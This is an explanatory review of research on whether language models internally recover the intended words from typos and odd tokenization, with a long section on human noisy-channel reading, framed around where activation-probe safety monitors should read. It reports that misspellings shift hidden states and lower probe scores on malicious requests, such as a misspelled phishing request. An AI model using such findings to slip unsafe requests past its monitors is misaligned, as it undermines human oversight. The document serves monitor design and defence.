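# Do language models internally repair corrupted input, and where should safety monitors read?

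## What are input repair and internal monitors?

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it, one small piece at a time. The text it receives often contains errors, such as typos, missing words, or letters that a scanner has read as digits, but the model usually answers anyway. Internal repair is processing inside the model that restores the information or the computation that the intended text would have produced. An internal monitor is a small detector that reads the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer and flags unsafe requests or behaviour while the model runs. A typo changes those numbers, so a monitor can make mistakes on text that the model itself handles well.

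In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, "What is the capital of Crance?" The model suggested that they meant France and answered Paris, as it does when the spelling is right. But at the end of the message, where many monitors read, the model's internal vector pointed 44.2 degrees away from its direction for the correctly spelled question. When they misspelled "phishing" and "credentials" in a request for a phishing email, the model refused in the same words as it did for the correctly spelled request, but the vector turned by 31.6 degrees. A monitor that calculates its score from that vector will generally score the two spellings differently, even though the request and the answer are the same in substance. In their tests, a few typos lowered the score by at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one in twenty malicious messages.

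If the model internally recovers from the typo, perhaps the monitor could read the recovered version. This depends on where recovery happens and what "recovery" means.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Most models use byte-pair encoding for this. According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), this method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. It then applies those merges in the same order to any new text. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens, even though the vocabulary would allow other cuts, such as "c" and "at" for "cat".

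The model looks up a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). The vector it holds at one layer for one token position is a hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts this in one line:

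h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, a is the attention output and f is the feed-forward output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and point out that whatever one layer writes into it stays there unless a deeper layer deletes it. A typo's trace therefore does not fade by itself, and deeper layers have to cancel it, outweigh it or leave it unused.

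Attention in these models takes in information only from earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for studying that position. The direction of attention also limits where repair can happen. In a clean run, the model processes the intended text, and in a corrupted run, it processes a damaged version. The two runs are identical before the error site, which is the position or positions where the damage sits. At the error site, the model can use only the preceding words as context. "The capital of" helps identify "Crance" as "France", but when the clue comes later in the sentence, only positions after the error can combine it with the damaged word.

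### What a typo does to the tokens

A single wrong letter can replace one token with another, leaving the token count unchanged, or split a word into more tokens. David and colleagues restrict their measurements at the error site to typos of the first kind. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second kind. The word "young" is a single token, but the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". To separate the effect of the typo from the effect of the extra token, they also fed their models correctly spelled text split in unusual places, such as "y" and "oung". According to *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, those that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

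Adjacent-key typos like "Crance" are one of several kinds of damage. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, shuffle the letters inside words, delete whole words, and replace words with function words such as "of". Scanning errors swap characters that look alike, such as O and 0 or I and 1. *TokSuite* includes these errors, as do Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, test a more extreme case. They leave the text intact but feed the model every word character by character, so "France" arrives as six tokens, a split unlike those the model was trained on.

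The amount of corruption varies between studies as much as the kind does. Labiosa and colleagues apply typos to 5% of characters. David and colleagues make about three character edits per message in their main test and put a typo in every second word in a harsher one. Garg and Beck corrupt up to all of the text they do not deliberately protect. A result at one level of corruption may well not hold at another.

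Damaged prompts count as corrupted input only if their intended meaning survives. David and colleagues checked this by having a separate language model compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and damaged prompts. It judged that the tested model had taken both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of pairs, but had given substantively the same response in only 76.6%. Most of the differences occurred when every second word had a typo. The model therefore handles light damage well, but heavy damage less well.

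### Probes and how to score them

The usual internal monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. The simplest is a linear probe at a single reading point, meaning one layer and one token position:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and the weights w and offset b are learned from prompts with known labels, such as malicious and benign. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that probes add little computation because they use hidden states the model already computes. Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, though its designs combine information from many positions.

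If a typo moves the hidden state from h to h′, the quantity inside σ changes by w · (h′ − h). A small shift along w can therefore move a message across the threshold, but a shift at right angles to w doesn't change the score, however large it is.

Two measures of monitor quality recur, AUC and the catch rate at 1% false alarms. AUC is the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The catch rate at 1% false alarms is the share of malicious inputs a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of benign inputs. This measure is more practical, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends it because it shows what share of cases a deployed probe can catch at a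 false alarm rate users would accept. Even at 1%, a popular service would get ten thousand false alarms for every million benign messages.

A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many targets when its threshold allows few false alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. Typos lowered the AUC of the probe that David and colleagues tested only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but they lowered its catch rate at 1% false alarms from 97.4% to 85.4%.

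### Comparing a clean and a corrupted run

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The 44.2-degree angle in the "Crance" example corresponds to a cosine of about 0.72. David and colleagues prefer degrees because cosines make moderate rotations look negligible. A 30-degree turn moves a vector about three times as far as a 10-degree turn, yet the cosines are 0.866 and 0.985. For comparison, they found that the end-of-message states of different prompts are 34.6 degrees apart on average.

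Similarity does not show whether a difference affects the answer. To test that, researchers use activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They run the model on a clean prompt, "What is the capital of France?", and save its hidden states. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, "What is the capital of Crance?", replacing one hidden state with the saved state from the same layer and position, and measure how far the model's preference for "Paris" moves towards its level in the clean run. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where clean information is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted states into the clean run tests which states are necessary, and the results can differ. A patched state also includes the results of earlier layers' computation, so if a patch at layer 10 restores the answer,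 the relevant computation may have happened before layer 10.

### Four meanings of "repaired"

Researchers have at least four different findings in mind when they write that a model has repaired its input.

Yang and colleagues look for a *decodable word*. At each layer, they compare every hidden state with the model's own vocabulary vectors and keep the five closest tokens. The recovery score is the share of distinct intended tokens that appear anywhere among those kept. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, use a stricter test, in which the single closest match at the word's last token must be the intended word. Llama2-7B, an older model, met this standard for about 40% of words broken up by typos. Decoding shows that the word is available, but a further experiment is needed to show that the model uses it.

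Labiosa and colleagues measure a *return to the clean state* geometrically. They average the hidden states over all positions and define divergence as one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted averages. Recovery is the fraction of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the last layer. This measure covers more than one word, but averaging can hide a large divergence at a single position, which may be the one a monitor reads. It also requires the clean text, which a deployed monitor does not have.

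*Faded influence* means that the damaged position no longer affects the answer. Garg and Beck patch clean states into that position and find that the effect on the output shrinks in deeper layers, while the effect of patching other positions grows. This could be where the model corrected the error, but the pattern would look much the same if the model had copied a wrong reading to later positions and stopped using the damaged one.

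The last meaning is *correct output*. Garg and Beck call an input repaired when the model still gives the right answer. Depending on the analysis, they judge this by exact match, word overlap or agreement with the clean run's output. This is the meaning users care about, but it gives the weakest evidence about what happens inside the model, because the model can guess a multiple-choice answer, or the damaged word may never have mattered.

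These findings do not always occur together. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Yang and colleagues could decode at most 54% of the intended tokens from Qwen2.5-7B under character-by-character segmentation, yet its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. They could decode up to 70% from Llama-3.2-3B, but its accuracy fell by 35.8 points. Labiosa and colleagues found a similar mismatch between internal geometry and accuracy. Under typos, the final-layer divergence of Llama-3-8B was about five times that of Phi-3.5, a smaller Microsoft model, yet Llama kept 87–90% of its correct answers and Phi kept 60–72%. Both comparisons are between models that differ in much besides repair, so they do not prove that the measures are unrelated within one model, but they do show that one measure cannot be used as a substitute for another.

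### Self-repair after ablation

"Self-repair" is an established term for a network compensating for damage to its own components, rather than to its input. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the model intact text but replace the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) with its output on unrelated text. They then measure how much later components compensate. Suppose the head by itself adds 0.5 to the model's raw score for the correct next token. If removing its contribution lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the 0.3 that other components made up. Rushing and Nanda found the effect in several model families. It was incomplete and varied from token to token, sometimes overshooting, and perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step alone, which rescales the vector.

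*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which look unimportant until the primary heads are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already active in the undamaged model, so some apparent compensation is not a response to the removal. These findings do not show that models fix typos, but they complicate experiments that study typos by removing parts of the network, because a backup can make an important part look unnecessary.

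### The proposal

The proposal to test is that a monitor should read at the layer and token position where repair is complete. If the model turns a damaged request back into something like the intended one, a probe trained on clean text should receive familiar hidden states from that point on. David and colleagues come closest to this proposal. They move the reading a few tokens downstream, where they describe the hidden states as having "already settled", but they keep the layer fixed.

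Besides a settled state, the proposal needs a reading point that is roughly the same across prompts and kinds of damage, because where the monitor reads has to be chosen in advance. That point may differ under each of the four meanings of "complete". The hidden state there must also still carry the information the monitor is meant to detect, which it may not if the reading point is too late. In Llama2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues could decode the intended word best around layer 15 and less well after that, possibly because the model had begun to represent the next word instead.

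## How do people recover the intended words from faulty text?

People read past typos too, and psychologists have a mathematical theory that describes how they do it and predicts which errors they will undo. Reading experiments give some idea of when the recovery happens. This timing matters for the proposal because a monitor that reads after an error has to wait long enough for the recovery to happen.

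### The noisy channel

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described communication as sending a message through a channel that may add noise. The receiver gets only the noisy version and must infer the original. *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)’s Noisy-Channel Inference* (Fang, 2023) connects this idea with early programs for character recognition and spelling correction, and then with theories of human reading.

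In reading, the message is what the writer meant and the text is what reaches the reader. Noise covers typing slips, dropped words and the reader's own misreadings. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate messages:

P(message | text) ∝ P(text | message) × P(message)

P(message) is the prior, or how likely the reader would think the writer was to mean this message before seeing the text. P(text | message) is the channel probability, or how likely that message was to end up as this text. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each candidate message's product by the sum of the products for all candidates gives its probability.

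Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, brought this reasoning into the study of sentence comprehension. Nearly all formal theories at the time assumed that a reader first settles on a definite sequence of words and then works out the grammar. Levy let the reader stay unsure of the words. If w* is the sentence on the page and w is a sentence the reader might take it for, then

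P(w | w*) ∝ P(w) × Q(w, w*)

P(w) comes from a grammar whose rules have probabilities, and Q measures how easily one string could be mistaken for the other. Levy made Q decrease exponentially with the Levenshtein distance, the fewest letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. "At" is one letter away from "as" and "toward" is five away, so a reader who sees "at" has much more reason to suspect that the intended word was "as" than a reader who sees "toward".

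Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, applied the same rule to the meaning people take from a whole sentence. Fang points out that the reader in their theory perceives the text correctly and allows for errors by the writer, whereas Levy's reader allows for errors of perception.

### A worked example

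The sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally describes a mother handing her daughter to a candle. The writer may have meant "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" and dropped the "to". The following invented numbers show how the rule balances the two considerations.

Suppose the literal message has a prior of 0.01, since few people would want to say it, and a channel probability of 0.95, since most sentences arrive as their writers intended, giving a product of 0.0095. Suppose the plausible message has a prior of 0.99 and the chance of losing the "to" is 0.02, giving a product of 0.0198. The plausible reading then has a probability of 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.0095), or about 68%.

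To reach the sensible message in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", the reader has to suppose that someone added a "to" by mistake. If that mistake has a probability of 0.002, the product falls to 0.00198 and the plausible reading gets only about 17%. The priors are the same as before, and only the kind of error has changed.

The Bayesian "size principle", as Gibson and colleagues call it, is a reason to expect added words to be rarer than dropped ones. A slip that drops one word from "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" can drop any of eight words, so it will drop "to" fairly often. A slip that adds a word could add any of thousands, in any of several places, so it is much less likely to add "to" in exactly the right place.

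The other predictions follow from changing one number at a time in the candle example. Readers should undo a single error more readily than two, because if the plausible reading required two dropped words instead of one, at 0.02 each, its share would fall from 68% to 4%. They should trust the wording less when the source is error-prone, because doubling the chance of a dropped word would raise the plausible reading's share to 81%. They should trust the wording more when the writer often means odd things, because if the literal message had a prior of 0.05 and the plausible one 0.95, the plausible reading's share would fall to 29%.

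A typo such as "Crance" is an easier case. No country has that name, so the literal reading has a prior close to zero. The reader only has to choose between words that could have been mistyped as "Crance", and after "the capital of" the obvious candidate is "France". Errors that produce another real word are harder to correct because the wrong word has its own meaning.

### Testing the predictions

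Gibson and colleagues gave people implausible but grammatical sentences and asked a yes-or-no question about each. Someone who answers yes to "Did the daughter receive something?" after the candle sentence has taken the plausible reading. The researchers used five pairs of constructions, which differed in how many words the reader would have to restore or remove. Each participant in the main experiments read 10 implausible sentences among 70 plausible ones.

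In *Language processing over a noisy channel*, a talk about this research, Gibson (2016) reports the percentage of literal answers. Subtracting those figures from 100% shows that people took the plausible reading 54% of the time when it required restoring one word, 34% when it required removing one, and 7% when it required larger changes. This order matches the worked example.

The researchers then kept the test sentences the same and changed the other sentences people read. When they put errors such as missing or swapped words into 30 of the 60 filler sentences, plausible readings of test sentences that were one word away from making sense rose from 44% to 57%. When they instead raised the share of implausible sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen, plausible readings fell from 44% to 27%. A general preference for sensible meanings would not explain why people read the same sentences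 differently.

In *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025) repeated the test with 40 adults recruited online. Half read 30 additional sentences with errors, such as "in the time of nick", and the other half read the same sentences without errors. The two groups had similar results.

| What the reader must undo | Plausible readings, Gibson and colleagues | Ryskin and colleagues, clean surroundings | Ryskin and colleagues, errors nearby |
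|---|---|---|---|
| One missing word | 54% | 53% | 64% |
| One added word | 34% | 37% | 43% |
| Larger changes, or two swapped nouns | 7% | 11% | 30% |

When Ryskin and colleagues estimated each person's tendency separately, they found that some people read nearly all the test sentences literally, while others nearly always took the plausible meaning. Averages such as the 53% figure therefore describe the population better than they describe any one reader. The theory can accommodate this variation if people differ in how much noise they expect.

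The preference for undoing deletions may also explain a common grammatical error. In Gibson's account of earlier experiments, people asked to continue "The key to the cabinets" often used "were", but people given "The keys to the cabinet" rarely used "was". If readers more readily suspect that a plural "s" was dropped than that one was added, they will sometimes take "key" for "keys" but seldom take "keys" for "key". A second cue that the subject is singular should then make the error less likely, and wrong continuations were indeed rare after "A key to the cabinets".

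All these test sentences were intact, with no "to" actually dropped. The experiments therefore measure how readily people override a legitimate sentence, which is a stricter test than fixing a typo. Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025), in *SPACER*, used real mistakes. They took 576 utterances from recordings of spontaneous speech in which the speaker had corrected a word, removed the correction, and asked people to fix any word that seemed wrong. One speaker said retired people "don't want the heat of the northeast" but meant the cold.

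People changed a word in only 45% of their responses to these utterances, and in 22% of responses to 480 other utterances that the speakers had left unchanged. They were more likely to make a change when the wrong word sounded similar to a better candidate or did not fit what came before, much as the formula predicts. But agreement between people was low, and their changes did not always match the speaker's. One participant changed a "fish store" on the east coast to a "tourist store", when the speaker had only wanted to say "northeast". So people often fail to recover the intended word, even when they have time to think and are told to look for mistakes.

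### Adjusting to the source

If people estimate how noisy a source is, their interpretations should depend on who is speaking. Gibson describes an experiment in which the same person recorded implausible sentences with and without a foreign accent. The accent increased plausible interpretations by about 20% for sentences like the candle example and about 15% for sentences like "The businessman benefited the tax law". It made no significant difference for "The ball kicked the girl", where a listener would have to undo two changes.

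People also learn which errors to expect. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Ryskin and others. Readers retyped what they believed were transcripts of someone's speech, correcting anything the speaker seemed not to have intended. One group had seen many sentences with swapped words, and another had seen a mixture of errors. The first group more often corrected "The oven cleaned the grandmother" by swapping the nouns back. Both groups had reason to distrust the transcripts, so the difference must come from the kind of error they expected.

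Ryskin and colleagues also tested 28 people with aphasia, a language impairment that in this group followed a stroke, and 19 people of roughly similar age without it. Those with aphasia chose the plausible reading more often, even after the researchers allowed for guessing, as one would expect from people used to missing parts of what they hear and read. But it was unclear from the data whether the people with aphasia adjusted to errors in the surrounding sentences.

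### Good-enough reading

On the main rival account, the "good-enough" view, people quickly settle on a meaning that serves their purpose and skip computations that would take more effort. They misread a sentence because they stop processing it early, without estimating the noise in the text.

Both accounts can explain why people misread the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". In 2001, Christianson and colleagues found that many people who read it said that the man had hunted the deer, and most also said that the deer had run into the woods. No grammatical analysis allows both, because "the deer" cannot be the object of "hunted" and the subject of "ran" at once. On the good-enough account, readers first take "the man hunted the deer" as a unit and then fail to revise that reading fully when they reach "ran".

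Levy attributes the same answers to a similarly worded sentence that does allow both statements, "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". A reader who is unsure whether there was an "it" can reasonably believe both. To test this, Levy built a small grammar from analysed English text and had a program list the 100 most probable analyses for each of 22 sets of sentences. Analyses in which the man hunts the deer were more common for the original wording than for a version with a comma after "hunted", which matches the pattern in the human answers. This shows that uncertainty about the words is enough to produce the effect, but not that readers considered the missing "it".

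Recent work on comparative illusions distinguishes the accounts a little better. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to most people until they try to say what it means. The first half refers to a number of people, but the second half gives no number to compare with that. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) analysed ratings of such sentences from 494 people in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*. Participants judged the classic version to be as acceptable as well-formed comparisons. The illusion is weaker with "than the teacher has" than with "than I have", and earlier theories did not explain why.

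Zhang and colleagues calculated how strong each illusion should be, using language models to estimate the priors of possible intended sentences and people's own judgements for the channel probabilities. The estimates tracked the ratings, including the difference between "I" and "the teacher", and explained variation that the sentence's own probability could not. A good-enough account can attribute people's acceptance of these sentences to superficial reading, but it needs something more to explain why they accept some more readily than others.

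Still, the two accounts could both be true. Zhang and colleagues treat the noisy channel as a description of what readers compute, and good-enough processing as a possible description of how they compute it. A reader who uses quick shortcuts might arrive at roughly the answers Bayes' rule would give. Some evidence, however, challenges a purely shallow account. People who have seen swapped words start to undo swaps in particular, which careless reading does not explain. Careless reading might explain why errors in the surrounding text raise the share of plausible readings, since people may pay less attention to a messy text.

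Fang raises a different objection, that readers in these experiments may have misread the sentences, seeing a "to" that was not there, rather than inferred anything about the writer. Fang also argues that isolated sentences on a screen are hardly communication, so there is no writer to make allowances for. Ryskin and colleagues' design somewhat weakens the first objection. The sentence stayed on the screen next to the question and participants could reread it as often as they liked, yet they still took the plausible reading about half the time when a "to" was missing. But they did not have to reread the sentence, and those who did could have misread it again.

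A third explanation is that people understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question about it. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025) shows how much the task can matter. The study used German, where the article marks who does what, so "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" means that the bone has eaten the dachshund. The object comes first, which is grammatical but much rarer than putting the subject first. Swapping the articles gives the usual order and a sensible meaning.

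People often took the sensible meaning of such sentences when answering yes-or-no questions. They rarely did so when the implausible sentence already had the usual order, where swapping the articles would produce a less common structure. Swapping the nouns would have restored sense equally well in both cases, so people seem not to have considered it. Yet participants frequently swapped nouns when Bader and Meng asked them to correct the sentences. Bader and Meng attribute this to the task changing the prior, since people told to correct a sentence already know that something is wrong with it. Corrections made on request are therefore weak evidence of what happens during ordinary reading.

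### What damaged text costs the reader

Eye movements give a more direct view of reading than answers to questions, which show what readers concluded but not when. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested a popular internet claim that people can easily read text even when the letters inside words are out of order. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had two letters switched.

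| Text | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Backward eye movements | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | solve | 255 | 10.4 | 15.0% | 236 ms |
| Letters switched inside the word | slove | 227 | 11.4 | 17.6% | 244 ms |
| Letters switched at the end | sloev | 189 | 12.6 | 17.5% | 246 ms |
| Letters switched at the beginning | oslve | 163 | 13.0 | 21.5% | 259 ms |

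The students answered comprehension questions accurately in all conditions, although half of them said there were a few words they had not understood. Switching letters inside a word still slowed reading by 11%, and switching them at the beginning slowed it by 36%. Reading slowed mostly because the students made more fixations. With the beginnings jumbled, they made 25% more, and each lasted about 10% longer.

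Replacing letters disrupts reading much more than reordering them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced letters inside the word, as in "pncblem" for "problem", and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the beginning, as in "fyoblem". If readers relied on context alone, the two kinds of damage should slow them about equally. Readers evidently also use the letters that remain, which corresponds to the channel probability in the formula.

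The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, notes that people are often unaware of such misspellings even though they read more slowly. Readers may therefore have done extra processing even when they answer correctly or report that the text seemed fine.

### Doubt about earlier words

Readers can notice jumbled letters at the word itself, but they notice other errors only later. The beginning of "He swept the flour that he spilled" leads readers to expect "floor", and they go back to "flour" more often than they do in a sentence that leads them to expect "flour". They may have kept some doubt about the word, or they may have confidently misread it as "floor" and noticed the mistake at "spilled".

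*Eye movement evidence that readers maintain and act on uncertainty* (Levy, Bicknell and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment designed to tell these apart. It used the sentence "The coach smiled at the player tossed the frisbee", in which someone tossed the frisbee to the player. The sentence is grammatical but hard to read, because "tossed" looks as though the player did the tossing. That reading would be correct if "at" were "as", as in "The coach smiled as the player tossed the frisbee".

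The researchers changed two words independently. Some versions replaced "at" with "toward", which resembles no word that would fit. Some replaced "tossed" with "thrown", which cannot be an ordinary past-tense verb. If readers still consider "as" possible when they reach the verb, "tossed" should suddenly make "as" more probable and disturb them. Versions with "toward" or "thrown" should not produce the same jump. Levy's model measures the disturbance as the change in the reader's probabilities for everything read so far.

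Forty people read sentences built on 24 such patterns. They had the most trouble when "at" was combined with "tossed". They looked back from the verb more often, and took longer to get past it, than expected from the separate effects of the two words. Both differences were statistically significant across readers and across sentences. In this version, readers also looked back at the preposition most often, though on well under a tenth of trials, and answered questions about these sentences least accurately.

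Readers who confidently misread "at" as "as" would have found "tossed" easier than "thrown", the opposite of the observed effect. The result therefore favours lingering doubt, at least about short function words like "at", the only kind the experiment tested. The effect is subtle and the sample fairly small, so the pre-registered replication by Cutter, Filik and Paterson (2022), *Do readers maintain word-level uncertainty during reading?*, is also worth reading before relying heavily on it.

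### Brain responses to errors that people can fix

Scalp electrodes record two well-known responses to a word that does not belong. The N400 is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word. The P600 is a positive voltage around 600 milliseconds after the word, and researchers long associated it with grammatical errors. Gibson and collaborators proposed that it appears when the reader can correct the error, whether or not the error is grammatical.

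To test this, researchers had 24 people read 160 items such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing…", each with four possible endings. The expected word here was "anecdote". "Anecdotes" is a grammatical error with an obvious correction. "Hearse" makes no sense and doesn't resemble a word that would. The most important ending for the test was "antidote", which also makes no sense but looks and sounds like "anecdote".

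"Hearse" produced only an N400. "Anecdotes" produced a P600, and "antidote" produced both a P600 and an N400 (p < .001 for each effect). Faulty grammar does not explain the P600 for "antidote", which is a singular noun just like "anecdote". Of the two meaningless endings, only "antidote" let a reader guess the intended word, and only "antidote" produced a P600. Ryskin and colleagues (2021), in *An ERP index of real-time error correction*, likewise treat a brain response as a sign that correction is under way.

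Results with foreign accents make it harder to treat the P600 as a signal that repair has taken place. Wu and Cai describe a 2012 study by Hanulíková and others in which Dutch listeners heard a noun with the wrong article. The error produced a P600 when a native speaker made it, but not when a Turkish speaker of Dutch did. A later study of Spanish found much the same for errors that English speakers often make, but errors they seldom make still produced a P600, somewhat later than usual.

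Yet listeners are more willing to look past the literal words of someone with an accent, as the candle sentences showed. If the P600 simply measured correction, errors in accented speech should produce a P600 at least as large as errors in unaccented speech. Wu and Cai suggest that listeners do not treat an error they expect from a speaker as something to repair. Listeners may instead correct such errors with so little effort that no large response follows. Either way, the absence of a P600 does not show that the listener has missed the intended meaning.

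### How long recovery takes

The timing of the P600 gives an estimate of the delay. At the 255 words per minute that Rayner and colleagues measured for normal text, a reader spends about 235 milliseconds on each word, so by 600 milliseconds the eyes would be two or three words further on. The estimate is rough because people in brain-recording experiments do not usually read at their own pace, and the response may begin well before its peak.

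The more important delay comes from where the clue appears in the text. "Spilled" casts doubt on "flour", and "tossed" casts doubt on "at", but each comes three words after the word it casts doubt on. Readers could not have settled the matter at "flour" because they had not yet seen the clue. In another sentence, the clue might come ten words after the error, or before it, as in "the capital of Crance". There is therefore no fixed number of words after which human readers have recovered the intended word.

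Readers can handle late clues in two ways. They can keep several candidates in mind, which lets them change their interpretation without looking again but requires them to maintain more than one analysis of the sentence, or they can go back and reread. According to Levy, about 10–15% of eye movements in ordinary reading go backwards. Many of these are tiny corrections after the eye has overshot its target, but about one in six backward movements belongs to a longer series that returns to a much earlier part of the text. Levy explains that looking again is useful when a new word has changed the reader's beliefs about earlier ones. Under a theory in which readers are always certain of the words they have already read, going back would never be worth the time.

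Language models could in principle keep candidates open in the same way, but experiments on models would have to test whether they weigh them as people do. Models cannot go back to an earlier word as a reader does, because no position can attend to later ones. A correction prompted by "spilled" can therefore appear only at positions after "flour".

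## Do language models recover the intended word?

A language model cannot reread a misspelled word, but it can keep processing the word in every layer. Several research groups have searched models' hidden states for the intended word and often found it. The most detailed evidence comes from correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces. Unlike misspelling, this splitting loses no information, so results for one may not hold for the other.

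### Assembling words from fragments

Models have to assemble words even when the text contains no errors, because tokenizers often split rare words. If a tokenizer splits "cygnet" into "cyg" and "net", neither piece means a young swan. Researchers call the step that combines the pieces detokenization.

Tsuji and colleagues summarise two earlier accounts of what a model's layers do. In 2022, Elhage and others reported that early layers turn tokens into larger units such as words, and that late layers turn these units back into tokens. In 2024, Lad and others divided the layers into four stages. The first combines neighbouring tokens, the second adds information from the wider context, the third shifts towards predicting the next token, and the last removes noise and sharpens the prediction. If this is right, a model should join the pieces of a word in its early layers and use the rest of the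 sentence to interpret it in somewhat later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues, also in 2024, looked for the assembled words themselves. In Llama2-7B, they found about 40% of the words that typos had broken up, which suggested that detokenization can recover the intended word despite some spelling errors. But they used isolated words, so the model had no sentence to help it choose between candidates.

In principle, misspellings are harder to repair than words split into letters, because the model has to choose between possible intended words. Joining the five separate letters of "house" gives exactly one word, but the misspelling "hoise" is one letter away from both "house" and "noise". To choose between them, the model needs some equivalent of the prior in the noisy-channel formula.

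### Decoding words from separate letters

Yang and colleagues studied the case in which the letters are all correct. To decode words from the hidden states, they multiplied each state by the model's input embedding matrix, which holds the vector for every incoming token:

p(j, l) = softmax(W · h(j, l))

Here h(j, l) is the hidden state at position j and layer l, W is the input embedding matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens, a more common method, applies the output matrix that the model uses to predict its next token. The input matrix is a more natural choice for finding a word the model has just read.

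In symbols, their recovery score at layer l is

R(l) = |T ∩ P(l)| / |T|

T is the set of distinct intended tokens, and P(l) contains the five most probable tokens from every position. "What is natural gas?" would normally give five tokens, counting the question mark. If four of them are in P(l), the score is 0.8.

The table shows each model's highest score at any layer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the model's accuracy.

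| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with separate letters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

On three other sets of questions, the highest scores ranged from 51% to 97%, and each model's curve across layers kept much the same shape. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, and they stayed decodable in later layers. Llama recovered some words early and many more in its middle and late layers.

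The score counts a word decoded anywhere in the text, so it could include chance matches at unrelated positions. To check this, Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis, looking for each word only at the positions of its own letters. The scores fell slightly, but the curves looked the same. The layer where recovery began also stayed largely the same when they kept between one and twenty tokens instead of five. The overall pattern didn't change when they cut words into random fragments instead of single letters.

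The score may still overstate recovery because it counts tokens such as question marks, which are a single character under either segmentation and don't have to be reconstructed. Longer tokens are a better test, and the models differed more on them. For tokens with five or more characters, Gemma recovered 82%, Llama 72% and Qwen only 39%, although Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens. Yet Qwen still answered about 93% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, which seems unlikely if it had failed to identify most of the longer words. More likely, it represented them in a form that this method does not detect.

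### Does the model use the words it recovers?

To test whether models depend on the decodable words, Yang and colleagues removed each recovered word from the hidden states and measured how many questions the model still answered correctly. They treated each word as a direction w in the space of hidden states and subtracted the part of the state that lay along it:

h ← h − (h · w)w

If the word's direction w is (1, 0) and the state h is (3, 4), removing the component of h along w gives (0, 4). The part of h at right angles to w doesn't change. The experiment applied this removal at the positions of the word's letters, from a chosen starting layer through the last.

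Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers where words first became decodable. The drop shrank as the starting point moved deeper, until the removal made almost no difference. By that stage, the model had apparently already passed on the relevant information from the word.

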